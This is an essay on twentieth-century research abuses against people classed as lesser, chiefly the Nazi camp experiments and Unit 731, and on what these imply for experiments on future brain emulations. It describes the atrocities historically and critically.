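# Research abuses against people classed as lesser or as non-persons, and what they imply for brain emulations

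## Moral status, exclusion and brain emulation explained

Research ethics is the set of principles and rules for how scientists may treat the people and animals they study. Much of it took shape after scandals. In the twentieth century, doctors and scientists in several countries infected, injured or killed people to get data, or left them sick when a treatment existed. In the most notorious cases they chose people whom their society already looked down on: prisoners, poor Black farmers, disabled children. Classing subjects as less than full persons may lead researchers to harm them. It may also be an excuse that researchers find afterwards, or it may simply mark a gap in the rules that they would have exploited against anyone.

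The same question applies to brain emulations, which are working computer models of individual human brains. None exists yet, but some neuroscientists hope to build one, and a laboratory that owned one could experiment on it. If the staff regarded it as only a program, they might treat it much as earlier researchers treated people they classed as lesser or as non-persons.

### Moral status and personhood

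A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it and not merely damage it. A vandal who slashes a painting wrongs its owner, not the painting, but a man who kicks a dog wrongs the dog. *Moral status*, a philosophical text from Cambridge University Press, traces the difference to interests, since things can go well or badly for a dog but not for a painting or a car.

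Full moral status is the degree of moral status that most people take an ordinary adult human to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, it chiefly brings a very strong presumption against interference. Others may not kill such a being, experiment on it or make it suffer, and a benefit to third parties does not normally justify doing so. The presumption can be overridden, perhaps when a great many lives are at stake, but overriding it is still regrettable. Most people think it would be forbidden to run a drug trial that killed one healthy adult and saved five patients. Many of them would allow the trial if it killed a rabbit instead. One explanation is that the rabbit has some moral status but less than the adult. Another is that the two have the same status but the rabbit loses less by dying. Kant recognised no lesser degree of moral status.

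A being's moral status does not depend on whether anyone recognises it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have routinely denied it, wholly or partly, to groups they saw as "other", such as foreigners, racial minorities, women and the physically disabled. Such denial changes how people treat the victims but not what they owe them, so it makes sense to say that researchers wronged people they sincerely regarded as lesser.

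The word "person" has one meaning in ethics and another in law. In ethics, a person is a being with full moral status, such as any ordinary adult. Some philosophers reserve the word for beings that can act on moral reasons, which would exclude newborn babies. In law, a person is a being or body that can hold rights and duties, such as a limited company. Kurki (2023) notes in *Legal Personhood* that Western legal systems denied full legal personhood to slaves, and that under the English common-law doctrine of coverture a wife's legal status was largely absorbed into her husband's. Having one kind of personhood therefore doesn't guarantee having the other. A company is a legal person though nobody owes it anything for its own sake, and an enslaved woman was a person in the moral sense regardless of what the courts held.

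Even the legal definition of a person is open to dispute. In 2014 a New York court declined to give chimpanzees legal rights because they cannot bear duties. Kurki points out that a definition requiring duties as well as rights would also exclude infants. Lawyers can therefore exclude a being by choosing the definition, without discussing how it feels or what anyone owes it.

### Moral exclusion and dehumanization

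In psychology, moral exclusion means placing individuals or groups outside the boundary within which people think rules of fairness and care apply. In *Moral exclusion and injustice*, Opotow (1990) writes that people see those outside the boundary as nonentities, expendable or undeserving, so harming them seems acceptable or even just. Her definition covers everything from everyday discrimination to genocide. A mild example is a farmer who would never cheat a neighbour but pays migrant pickers half of what he promised and sees nothing unfair in it.

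Dehumanization means seeing or treating people as less than human. The psychologist Nick Haslam's review *Dehumanization* (2006) distinguishes likening people to animals from likening them to objects or automata. A prison guard who calls inmates rats is likening them to animals, while a surgeon who speaks of "the liver in bed four" is likening a patient to an object. The surgeon probably does not dislike the patient, and knows that the patient is human. Both points fit the current account in psychology. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) treats dehumanization as a matter of degree, separable from dislike, and holds that it need not involve a literal belief that the other person is an animal or a thing.

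The farmer and the surgeon also show that moral exclusion and dehumanization can occur separately. The farmer may see his pickers as fully human, with families and worries like his own, and still think he isn't bound by a promise to them. The surgeon may talk about livers rather than patients and still be scrupulous about consent.

### Three ways to lose protection

A class of beings can lose protection in at least three ways, so "they were treated as less than human" is too imprecise to explain much.

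One is denial of capacity, the claim that a being cannot suffer or cannot be harmed in the relevant way. This is a factual claim that evidence can support or undermine, and it is sometimes true. Splitting a stone does not wrong it, and a being with no capacity for harm needs no protective rule. The danger is that people will make the claim falsely, or on thin evidence, about a being whose suffering would be inconvenient. The claim can also be partial, as when a doctor accepts that a group of patients feels pain but holds that they feel less of it than others would.

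Discounting is different because the researcher admits that the being can be harmed but gives the harm less weight than the same harm to others. Suppose an experiment would do 10 units of harm to its subject and bring 4 units of benefit to everyone else. If the harm is counted in full, it outweighs the benefit. A researcher who counts it at a quarter of its size weighs 2.5 units against 4 and goes ahead, without denying any of the subject's pain. If the subject has full moral status, the presumption against interference is supposed to stop the researcher from weighing harm against benefit at all. Classing a person as lesser can therefore remove this protection and also reduce the weight given to the harm.

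Discounting animals' interests has respectable defenders. *The discounting defense of animal research* (2015) examines the bioethicist Baruch Brody's version and, like Brody, assumes that all sentient animals have moral status. It points out that Brody never says, even roughly, how large the discount should be. This is a serious omission, because a large enough discount would permit almost any experiment.

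There is evidence that people can give a being less moral weight without first denying its mental capacities. *Humans first* (Caviola and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies in which 2,217 participants were asked to choose between humans and animals. Most prioritized the humans even when told that the animals had equal or more advanced mental capacities, and the paper concludes that species membership itself was the main driver. Because the studies compared species, they cannot show that people discount other humans in the same way, but they do show that people can believe two beings have equal mental capacities and still give them unequal weight.

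The remaining way is exclusion from the rules, which means that a protective rule does not cover a being, whatever anyone believes about its worth. In the United Kingdom, according to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and squid) needs a licence, and every application must weigh harms against benefits. A researcher who works on honeybees needs no such licence, even if she is convinced that bees feel pain and that their pain matters a good deal.

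These three things are independent, as an invented case shows. A clinic is testing a drug that causes an hour of severe pain after each injection. Under the clinic's rules, registered patients must consent in writing and may end the trial at any moment. Volunteers run short, so the clinic recruits labourers from a nearby hostel, none of whom is a registered patient.

Three doctors give the injections. Dr Adler believes that men used to hard physical work barely feel the drug, which is a denial of capacity. Dr Brandt knows that they feel it but discounts it, because he thinks a labourer's bad hour matters less than a clerk's. Dr Costa is sure that the drug hurts the labourers exactly as it would hurt her and, if asked, would say that their pain counts as much as anyone's. But when a labourer tells her that he wants to stop, she checks the protocol, sees that only registered patients have a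 right to withdraw, and gives him the next injection.

Costa's failure to stop doesn't show that she was discounting the labourers. Suppose she would have done the same to an unregistered banker, or to her own brother. Then her opinion of labourers played no part, and she carried on because the rule didn't cover unregistered people. Likewise, if the clinic registers the labourers, Adler and Brandt must both put the syringe down when a man says stop, even if their opinions haven't changed.

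A good study of pain in manual workers might change Adler's mind, but it would not restrain Brandt or Costa, who already accept that the men suffer. Extending the rule would restrain all three if someone enforced it. Likewise, in historical records, a researcher's warm letter about the subjects does not show that they were safe, and a contemptuous remark does not by itself show that contempt was why they were used.

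### What a brain emulation would be

A brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic idea as scanning one brain in detail, building a software model from the scan and running the model on suitable hardware. With present methods, the scan would destroy the brain. After death, technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick and image the slices, and software traces which neurons connect to which. Modellers then add what the wiring does not reveal, such as how readily each cell fires, ideally from recordings made while the brain was alive. Finally, they run the model and connect it to a simulated or robotic body. An emulation has to produce the brain's behaviour through the same internal causes. *State of Brain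 Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would probably make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that doing so is a few decades away.

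Laboratories would have strong reasons to experiment on a brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom call an emulation an ideal test bed for neuroscience, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that clinicians hope to test neurological and psychiatric treatments faster and at lower cost than in trials on living subjects. To test a treatment meant to weaken a traumatic memory, researchers could save the emulation's state, make two copies, weaken certain connections in one, and put the same questions to both. If the altered copy lost the wrong memories, they could delete it, go back to the saved state and try again. They could also change how the model's cells respond to a chemical signal and watch whether the emulation became calmer or sank into despair. No trial on a living patient offers an exact copy of the patient for comparison or a way to undo the result. These same features leave the emulation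 badly exposed. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, warning that anybody with access to the computer could erase or change an emulation's mental states.

On the "mere software" view, an emulation is only a program, so nothing done to it can wrong it. This is a denial of capacity, and philosophers dispute it because they disagree about whether running the right program could be enough for a mind. But an emulation could lose protection even if nobody held this view. The head of a laboratory might accept that it suffers but count its suffering at a tenth of a patient's, or might believe that it matters as much as any patient but find that no rule mentions emulations.

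### The five historical cases

*Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* (Mead Jasperse and Kelly, 2023) lists the Nazi experiments, the Tuskegee syphilis study and the hepatitis studies at Willowbrook among the events that shaped today's research rules. The experiments of Unit 731, a secret unit of the Japanese army, and those that American doctors ran in Guatemala belong on the same list. The labels in the last column are shorthand, and in most cases more than one was used.

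| Case | Place | Years | People used | How the researchers classed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi camp experiments | Concentration camps in Germany and occupied Europe | Mid-1930s to 1945, mostly in wartime | Camp prisoners, including Jews, Roma, Poles and Soviet prisoners of war | Racial inferiors or enemies of the state, with lives already forfeit |
| Unit 731 | Pingfang, near Harbin, in Japanese-occupied Manchuria | About 1936 to 1945 | Prisoners, mostly Chinese, with some Russians, Koreans and Mongolians | Experimental material; staff called them "logs" |
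| Tuskegee syphilis study | Macon County, Alabama, United States | 1932 to 1972 | Black men, most of them poor | Patients of a different kind, in whom syphilis supposedly took a different course |
| Guatemala syphilis experiments | Guatemala | 1946 to 1948 | Prisoners, soldiers, psychiatric patients and sex workers | Foreigners and inmates to whom the usual standard of consent did not apply |
| Willowbrook hepatitis studies | Staten Island, New York, United States | 1950s to 1970s | Children with intellectual disabilities living in a state institution | Children with poor prospects, who would supposedly catch hepatitis anyway |

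## Nazi experiments on people whose lives were treated as forfeited

### From the hospital to the camp

In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a book in Germany arguing that the law should let doctors kill certain incurable patients, whose existence they called "life unworthy of life". Hoche described people with the most severe mental disabilities as "mentally dead". He denied that they had the capacity for self-awareness and concluded that they could make no claim to life. He also added up what their care cost the state and called them ballast. That complaint does not depend on what a patient can feel, and it could apply to anyone who needs expensive care.

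Binding and Hoche's proposal concerned hospital patients, not prisoners, and parliament did not adopt it. The Nazi government, which took power in 1933, began with sterilization. A law passed that July set up genetic health courts, which could order the sterilization of people with supposedly inherited conditions such as "feeble-mindedness", schizophrenia, epilepsy and alcoholism. Stern (2021), in *Cautions About Medicalized Dehumanization*, estimates that about 400,000 people were sterilized under the law. Reis, Wald and Weindling (2019), in *The Holocaust, medicine and becoming a physician*, estimate 350,000.

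Killing followed in 1939. Weisz and Hemstreet (2024), in *The Medical Professional Elimination Program*, trace it to a hospital in Leipzig, where parents asked the staff to end the life of their severely disabled baby. The doctors would not act without Hitler's permission. Hitler sent his physician, Karl Brandt, who saw the baby and quickly approved. Officials then built a system for killing disabled children, and later the T4 programme, in which doctors gassed adult psychiatric patients. The government officially ended T4 in August 1941 after public protest, but medical teams continued to kill patients less openly until the end of the war. T4 staff moved east and used their experience in the first extermination camps.

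In 1942 Rudolf Ramm, who made medical policy for the regime, also gave doctors a new account of their duties in a textbook of professional ethics. According to Weisz and Hemstreet, Ramm taught that a doctor owed loyalty to a racially pure people and should care only for its healthy members. A doctor who believed this could kill a disabled patient and still think he had kept the Hippocratic oath.

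These steps overlapped. German researchers were already experimenting on people without consent in the mid-1930s, mostly for eugenics, years before the state began gassing patients. The killing could also interrupt research. The neurologist Georg Schaltenbrand was studying whether multiple sclerosis could pass from one person to another when the authorities moved his subjects to other institutions, where many of them died in the killing programme. But each step made it more normal for doctors to treat a person's life as the state's to dispose of, and the war then filled the camps with people whose lives were treated that way.

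### The guidelines of 1931

Germany already had rules against such experiments, and a precedent concerning prisoners. In 1891, according to *50 years of the first ethics commission in Germany*, the Prussian interior ministry forbade prison doctors to give inmates tuberculin against their will, after an outcry over Robert Koch's experiments with it.

The fuller rules came after a disaster in Lübeck, where doctors gave newborns a tuberculosis vaccine that a laboratory had contaminated with live tuberculosis bacteria. More than 70 of the babies died. In February 1931 the interior minister issued guidelines for new treatments and for experiments on human beings. The clause on treatment, quoted in the article *The Nuremberg Code*, allowed a doctor to try something new only after the patient or a legal representative had been informed and had clearly consented, with an exception for emergencies.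 The *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation* (1931) had no such exception for experiments that were not meant to treat the subject, and forbade them without consent.

The rules formally remained valid until 1945, according to *The genesis of informed consent in the context of medical research ethics*, a German history of the subject. But the blog Cost of Living says the Enabling Act of 1933 left them without legal force. That is probably a mistake, since the act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament but did not repeal existing rules.

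The guidelines protected no camp prisoner, and weak enforcement explains this better than their wording does. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, the guidelines applied to everyone in Germany, and Dachau, Buchenwald and Ravensbrück were all in Germany. But they were a minister's circular, and doctors had ignored them even under the republic. The guidelines ruled out experiments on the dying, yet in 1932 Edmund Randerath reported injecting dying patients with Thorotrast, a contrast medium for X-rays. His colleagues did not protest.

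The SS, the Nazi paramilitary organisation under Heinrich Himmler, ran the camps outside the ordinary courts. Prosecutors later said, in the trial record reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, that Himmler could condemn these prisoners by a "stroke of his pen". Inmates therefore had no judge, medical board or newspaper that could make a doctor respect their right to refuse. This had the same effect as excluding them from the rules, although no rule did so.

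### Who the victims were

For decades nobody knew how many people German researchers had used. In *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism*, Weindling, von Villiez and colleagues (2016) tried to identify them one by one, linking files that named individuals into life histories. These files included experimental records, compensation claims, court papers and the tracing archive at Bad Arolsen. The life histories also showed when researchers had used the same person twice. For example, Father Leon Michałowski, a Polish priest held at Dachau, went through a malaria experiment in August 1942 and a freezing experiment that October.

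The team counted a victim as confirmed only if a reliable source, such as a record from the experiment itself, supported the case. It confirmed 15,754 victims, a figure best read as a minimum. It had not yet been able to confirm another 12,005 claims. Some of these may be wrong, because West Germany paid compensation for experiments, which gave survivors with severe injuries from other abuse a reason to describe that abuse as an experiment.

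The number of experiments fell in 1940, when the army called up medical researchers, then rose steeply from 1942 and peaked in 1943. The largest series involved infectious diseases. Claus Schilling's malaria research at Dachau had 1,091 confirmed victims, whom doctors infected and then treated with different combinations of drugs. Weindling and colleagues identified 618 of the twins whom Josef Mengele used at Auschwitz.

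Most of the victims survived, many of them with lifelong disabilities. The confirmed deaths include two very different things, experiments that killed people and research on the bodies of people who had been killed:

| What happened | Confirmed victims |
|---|---|
| Researchers used the person's body, for example after a "euthanasia" killing or an execution | 2,956 |
| The person died from the experimental procedure | 383 |
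| The person died, or somebody killed them, after the experiment | 781 |

Excluding the 2,956 bodies, 1,164 of the other 12,798 confirmed victims died, or about 9 per cent. The division is not perfectly clean, because the SS murdered a group of Jewish prisoners so that an anatomist in Strasbourg could have their skeletons, and it would be grotesque to call that research on the already dead.

Only 20 per cent of confirmed victims are recorded as Jewish and 2 per cent as Roma or Sinti. The other 78 per cent includes everyone whose ethnicity is unknown, so some of them may also have been Jewish, Roma or Sinti. The categories are also the Nazis' own, and one victim of the skeleton collection was a baptised Protestant. Even so, the researchers clearly also used people they did not consider racially inferior. Poles, both Catholic and Jewish, were the largest known national group, with 2,737 confirmed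 victims. Germans came next with 2,254, partly because so many were psychiatric patients. The victims of the malaria research included a Swiss conscientious objector. At Sachsenhausen, doctors tested amphetamines and physical endurance on British commandos captured in Norway, whom the Germans later executed.

The victims included disabled German children, Polish priests and British commandos. The Nazis regarded the children as a burden on the nation's health and the priests and commandos as enemies, but the state held all of them and claimed the power to kill them. Who was chosen seems to have depended heavily on who was available. About twice as many victims were men as women, and Weindling and colleagues suggest that one reason was that the camps held more men. At Ravensbrück, mainly a women's camp, the proportions were reversed.

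In some experiments, however, race not only made people available but was also the subject of the research. A doctor studying malaria could use anyone the SS would hand over, but Horst Schumann's X-ray sterilization experiments at Auschwitz used Jews because the regime wanted to stop Jews from having children. These experiments began in the period after November 1942, when racial aims came to the fore.

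### The high-altitude experiments at Dachau

Letters from one series of military experiments show how a doctor sought subjects. In May 1941 Sigmund Rascher, a member of both the SS and the Luftwaffe, the German air force, was on a medical course in Munich. British fighters could fly somewhat higher than German ones, and the Luftwaffe wanted to know what would happen to aircrew at such heights. In his *Letter to Heinrich Himmler requesting the use of SS prisoners* (1941), Rascher regretted that there had been no tests on "human material", since they were very dangerous and "nobody volunteers for them". He asked Himmler for "two or three professional criminals", adding in brackets that the feeble-minded would also do. He said that the subjects might die, and that monkeys had proved no use because they reacted too differently.

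Rascher began with a shortage of volunteers, then named two groups who could make it up. In complaining about the monkeys, he assumed that a prisoner's body would react to thin air as a pilot's would, since otherwise the results would be worthless. He had no theory that criminals suffered less than airmen.

Himmler's assistant Rudolf Brandt (no relation to Hitler's doctor) replied that prisoners would "gladly be made available". The Luftwaffe doctors were slower to act. In a memorandum quoted in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 1* (1946), Rascher's wife blamed the delay on Georg Weltz, who was supposed to organise the work. Weltz was afraid of Erich Hippke, the head of the Luftwaffe's medical service, who had reportedly called such experiments immoral. According to a prosecution brief in the Mazal Library record, Weltz later testified that Hippke had approved them in principle.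 The prosecution also said that two specialists at Weltz's institute refused to take part when they heard what Rascher was doing. If so, doctors could refuse, though these refusals did not protect the prisoners. Weltz went to Berlin and found Siegfried Ruff and Hans Wolfgang Romberg, who brought a mobile low-pressure chamber to Dachau early in 1942.

The doctors shut a prisoner in the chamber and pumped out air until the pressure matched that at a chosen altitude. In April 1942 Rascher reported to Himmler on 15 simulated parachute jumps from 12 or 13 kilometres, which the subjects had survived. He also described experiments he intended to be fatal. In one, he kept a 37-year-old Jewish man at the equivalent of 12 kilometres without oxygen until he died, and recorded his heart activity. Himmler told Rascher to repeat the experiment on other men condemned to death and to find out whether they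 could be revived. Anyone revived would have his sentence reduced to life in a concentration camp.

This offer mattered later, when the defendants presented the experiments as a bargain with condemned men. It came about a month and a half after the experiments had started, as the prosecutor James McHaney pointed out in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript. It also came too late for a prisoner named Wagner. Rascher had let him revive after his breathing stopped, then put him through another experiment that killed him. He explained to Himmler that the letter making the offer had not yet arrived.

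In October Rascher asked whether the offer applied to Poles and Russians. He wrote that they were the only prisoners he had been able to get, and that only some of them were under sentence of death. Rudolf Brandt answered that it did not. A German criminal who survived the test might therefore escape execution, while a Pole who survived the same test would not. Nationality determined whether the state owed a survivor anything, although it had little to do with what Rascher was trying to measure and the need for subjects cannot explain the distinction.

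More than 70 prisoners died in the series, and Himmler seems to have felt no need to deny it. In a letter to Rascher that October, he wrote that people who still rejected such experiments, and would rather let brave German soldiers die, were guilty of treason. He gave the prisoners' lives almost no weight against the soldiers' lives.

### Whether this was ordinary science

Weindling and colleagues treat the camp experiments as part of mainstream German medical research. They point to the involvement of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, the country's most prestigious research organisation, and of the German Research Fund. They reject the view, common from the 1950s onwards, that the experiments were pseudoscience, which let people regard them as separate from the rest of medicine. The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism and the Holocaust (2023) also rejected the idea that Nazi medicine was mere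 pseudoscience.

There is good evidence that news of the experiments spread within Germany's medical services. In October 1942 nearly 100 of their representatives attended a conference in Nuremberg on the effects of cold. According to the prosecution's closing statement, in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, Rascher and a colleague presented their freezing experiments there and made clear that they had used camp inmates and that some had died. Two months later the army's consulting physicians invited the colleague to repeat the talk.

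The quality of the work varied. According to the Mazal Library record, the judges at Nuremberg found that unqualified people had carried out many of the experiments, often at random and for no adequate scientific reason. But Aurey (2017), in *The Nuremberg Doctors' Trial*, observes that the judges moved away from distinguishing true science from false. They were right to do so, because better science would not have made the experiments acceptable. Whether a pilot can survive a jump from 12 kilometres was a sensible question, and a better-designed experiment would have answered it more reliably, but it would have wronged the prisoners just as much.

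### The doctors' trial and the claim that the victims were condemned anyway

The doctors' trial opened before an American military tribunal in December 1946. Twenty of the 23 defendants were physicians, including Karl Brandt. The tribunal convicted 16, sentenced seven of those to death, and set out ten principles for experiments, which became known as the Nuremberg Code. Rascher had died at Dachau in April 1945. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Doctors Trial* lists Ruff, Romberg and Weltz among the seven acquitted. Ruff's lawyer argued that Ruff believed the subjects were volunteers, that his own tests harmed nobody, and that he broke with Rascher on learning of the killings.

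A common defence was that the subjects were going to die anyway. Karl Gebhardt, an SS surgeon, relied on it most heavily. At Ravensbrück he and his assistants had wounded and infected prisoners, first 15 men and then 60 Polish women, to test sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. At least five subjects died. Gebhardt claimed that German courts martial had already sentenced the women to death for belonging to the resistance, and that the experiments gave them a chance to live.

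The prosecution first disputed the facts. In his opening statement, recorded in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, Telford Taylor said that most of the victims had never been sentenced to death, and that the only offence of those who had was to be Jews, Poles, Gypsies or captured Russian soldiers. In its closing statement, the prosecution added that nobody had proved that any sentence was reduced. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project record, the prosecutors said that execution had followed the experiments rather than being replaced by them. The SS executed at least six of the Ravensbrück women who had survived the experiments.

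In the judgment, which the Mazal Library reproduces, the judges found that the women had never had even the semblance of a trial. They added that even if the death sentences had been genuine, the laws of war might permit an army to execute a resistance fighter, but never to punish her by maiming or torture.

This second answer matters more for the general argument, because it doesn't depend on Nazi courts being a sham. A prisoner awaiting execution can still be tortured. His death sentence may shorten the future that an experiment can take from him, but it doesn't dull the pain or give a surgeon permission to cut him open. The women at Ravensbrück made this point when they protested, orally and in writing, that they would rather die than undergo more experiments.

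It is also odd to call the deaths inevitable, since Himmler could spare any prisoner he liked, as his offer to Rascher shows. The deaths were certain only because the regime had decided on them, and the doctors worked for the regime. A doctor who studies a patient dying of incurable cancer is in a different position, because nobody can save that patient.

Gebhardt's lawyer also made a legal argument, in a plea printed in the Mazal Library record. He said that Poland had ceased to exist as a "bearer of rights and duties" in September 1939, once Germany and the Soviet Union had divided it, so the international rules that protected people under occupation no longer covered Poles. This argument excluded people from the rules without judging their worth, and it would apply equally to a Pole whom Gebhardt admired. The prosecution replied that the earlier tribunal, which had tried the leading Nazis,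 had already rejected the argument on the grounds that a conqueror could not claim to have abolished a country while an army was still in the field trying to free it.

Other defendants tried to pass responsibility upwards. Karl Brandt told the court that when the state ordered an experiment in wartime, it also took the responsibility from the physician. Most of the others said that choosing the subjects had not been their job. McHaney replied that a doctor could not delegate the duty to find out whether his subjects had consented, and that the doctor could have asked them.

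### The comparison with American prisons

The defence also argued that doctors elsewhere did much the same. Karl Brandt's counsel collected 32 published experiments on at least 1,580 people, including soldiers, prisoners and people under sentence of death. The Mazal Library record shows that the lawyer said only two of the reports specifically mentioned volunteers. During the war, American doctors had infected prisoners in Illinois with malaria. According to Harkness's *Nuremberg and the Issue of Wartime Experiments on US Prisoners*, defence lawyers claimed there was no ethical difference between that and the work in the camps.

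The prosecution answered mainly through Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist and its expert on medical ethics. Ivy held that the American prisoners had volunteered after doctors explained the hazards. A defence lawyer asked him about giving condemned criminals dangerous doses of drugs so that their livers could be examined after execution. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 1* (1947), Ivy replied that this would be ethical if the prisoners had volunteered and the tests were necessary. So even the prosecution's expert did not object in principle to using condemned prisoners, provided they consented.

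That left Ivy open to the question of whether a prisoner can consent freely. According to a final defence statement from July 1947, in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, doctors who called their subjects volunteers were often deceiving themselves and were really exploiting the subjects' ignorance or poverty. The statement cited the American malaria forms as an example. Ivy was not neutral either. Harkness notes that Ivy had encouraged the governor of Illinois to set up a committee on prison research and had offered to chair it.

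The criticism of American prisons was serious, but it did little to defend the accused. It supposed that the Illinois prisoners might not have consented freely, whereas most of the defendants who had carried out experiments themselves admitted that they had never asked their subjects for consent.

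## Unit 731 and prisoners treated as material

### A water-supply department in Manchuria

Japan's army seized Manchuria, in north-east China, in 1931 and set up a puppet state there. The occupation gave Shiro Ishii, an army doctor who wanted Japan to have biological weapons, a supply of human subjects. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, describes the work at the first site, in the village of Beiyinhe, as a feasibility study. From the autumn of 1933, about ten military doctors worked there under false names to find out whether they could experiment on people in Manchuria and whether the results would be useful.

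In 1936 the army made the project an official unit, later known as Unit 731. Its formal name was the Epidemic Prevention and Water Supply Department of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in Manchuria. The name was a cover, although according to Tsuchiya (2005), Ishii's units also purified water for Japanese troops, using a portable machine he had invented. The permanent base at Pingfang, outside Harbin, had two prisons in the inner yard of its main building. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* puts the base's eventual staff at about 3,000. Sister units followed in other Chinese cities.

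Many of the researchers were civilians. Kyoto Imperial University supplied eight in the spring of 1938, and others soon joined them. The American historian Sheldon Harris writes in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era* that laboratory directors recruited students at leading universities with public lectures and films of human experiments.

Tsuneishi argues that the people involved needed secret units because they knew it was inhumane to use human subjects. If so, they thought medical ethics applied to their prisoners and went somewhere nobody would enforce it. The false names at Beiyinhe fit this reading, although people on any secret weapons project might use them. The recruiting films fit it less well, since somebody evidently expected medical students to watch them without protesting.

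### Special transfer

Tsuchiya writes that the military police had arrested the prisoners, most of them Chinese, as spies or resisters and meant to execute them without trial, and that Ishii and his colleagues thought it better to use them for experiments than merely to kill them. Karl Gebhardt made much the same argument about the women at Ravensbrück, and it fails here for the same reason.

The army formalized the practice as *tokui atsukai*, usually translated as "special transfer". The military police arrested someone, a commander ordered the transfer, and an officer completed the papers and sent the prisoner to Unit 731. No court heard the case, so this was a clear case of exclusion from the rules. Harris quotes a former military police officer who sent four men this way and later called himself a war criminal. He said he had no sense at the time of taking part in a killing, because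 "I only filed the papers". *A Record of History* (Yu 2014), a report in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, describes then newly published documents that record 372 people sent by special transfer.

Kiyoshi Kawashima, a general in the army's medical service who ran one of the unit's divisions, later told a Soviet court that the prisons usually held 200 to 300 people, including some women and children. The children are very unlikely to have been spies. Kawashima also agreed with the prosecutor that everyone who entered the prison had to die there. According to a December 1949 press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, staff used anyone who survived an infection for further experiments.

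### Race and availability

Johnson (2021) argues in *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731's Human Experimentation* that racism significantly influenced the choice of subjects. He describes this racism as more a belief in Japanese superiority than a special contempt for other Asians. A secret wartime government report set out the "proper place" of each people in Asia, with the Japanese at the top. Johnson attributes the use of Russians partly to this belief and partly to decades of rivalry and war between Russia and Japan.

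Race probably helps explain why the army felt free to dispose of Chinese lives. But Japanese doctors also killed people outside this racial scheme once those people were in their power. In May and June 1945, surgeons at Kyushu Imperial University, who were not part of Unit 731, killed eight captured American airmen in experimental operations. As in Manchuria, the army had already decided to execute the prisoners.

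Some evidence suggests that the unit also used its own staff as research subjects. Yoshio Shinozuka, a former junior assistant at Pingfang, wrote in 2004 that after his friend Mitsuo Hirakawa, another junior assistant, caught plague, his superiors cut Hirakawa open alive. Hideo Shimizu, who joined the unit's youth corps at 14, fell seriously ill after an older member gave him bread, and he believes that the unit experimented on its trainees. Shimizu's account is only a suspicion, but Shinozuka named a man he knew. If Shinozuka was right, being Japanese and a colleague did not protect Hirakawa once his body was useful for research.

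### "Logs"

Staff at Pingfang called the prisoners *maruta*, which means logs, and identified them by number. In the usual account of the word's origin, the army told local officials that the complex was a lumber mill, and staff joked that the prisoners were the logs. TheCollector's *Unit 731* instead describes the joke as part of the answer given to curious local people. Neither version is supported by a document from the time, and the story is so neat that it may have arisen later.

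The evidence that staff used the word is much better, though most of it comes from former members speaking long after the war. Some may date from the Soviet trial of 1949. CCTV+'s *Russia-Japan/Germ Warfare/Experts* (2025), a Chinese state television report, quotes a Russian expert, Stanislav Slivko, as saying that the defendants had learned to regard their subjects as "logs". He was paraphrasing 76 years later, and the wording of the court record would be better evidence.

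A document from the time does use similar language. In early 1941 Kazuharu Tanimura, a surgeon at the army hospital in Datong, led a winter expedition into Inner Mongolia to study frostbite and battlefield surgery. His report, quoted by Tsuchiya, calls eight Chinese captives "living material" and refers to them as No. 1, No. 3 and so on. His team killed all eight. Yet the report also includes the men's names, the programme of a memorial service for them and Tanimura's message of condolence. Japanese laboratories also hold memorial services for their animals, so the service alone is little evidence that Tanimura saw the men as people, but he plainly knew who they were.

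The researchers at Pingfang used prisoners to learn how diseases and injuries affect human beings. In an experiment that Shinozuka described, an officer listened to a prisoner's heartbeat before a colonel gave the order to start cutting. Although the staff called the prisoners *maruta* (logs), they could not have sincerely believed that the prisoners lacked the capacities that matter. The doctors discounted the prisoners' lives instead. Johnson describes them as reasoning that the Japanese lives they might save far outweighed those of the prisoners they killed.

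It is harder to establish how the word affected the people who used it. One former member, quoted by Harris, used it when explaining why he had no regrets. He said that the logs were there for experiments, that "there was no guilt associated with the process", and that it was war. Another said that he had performed vivisections (operations on living people) for the Emperor, and that he felt very bad at first but "after a few operations I got used to it". He credited duty and repetition, and did not mention the word. In HowStuffWorks' *Unit 731*, a laboratory technician recalls the thrill of getting blood from a dying subject. He acknowledges that the subject was a person in pain, but says that "showing compassion for a person's death pains was of no value to me".

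These men also had reason to present their younger selves as numb or obedient when they explained themselves to interviewers. Their accounts fit equally well with the view that the label made killing easier and the view that dehumanization does not explain the doctors' conduct.

### The monkey papers

Members of the unit published in medical journals during the war. Johnson, citing Harris, says they disguised their human subjects as "monkeys". The best-documented example is a 1944 paper on the cause of a haemorrhagic fever, by Shiro Kasahara, Masaji Kitano and others. Kitano was then commanding Unit 731. The paper describes passing the disease from one "ape" to another and treats a temperature of 39.4°C as a fever.

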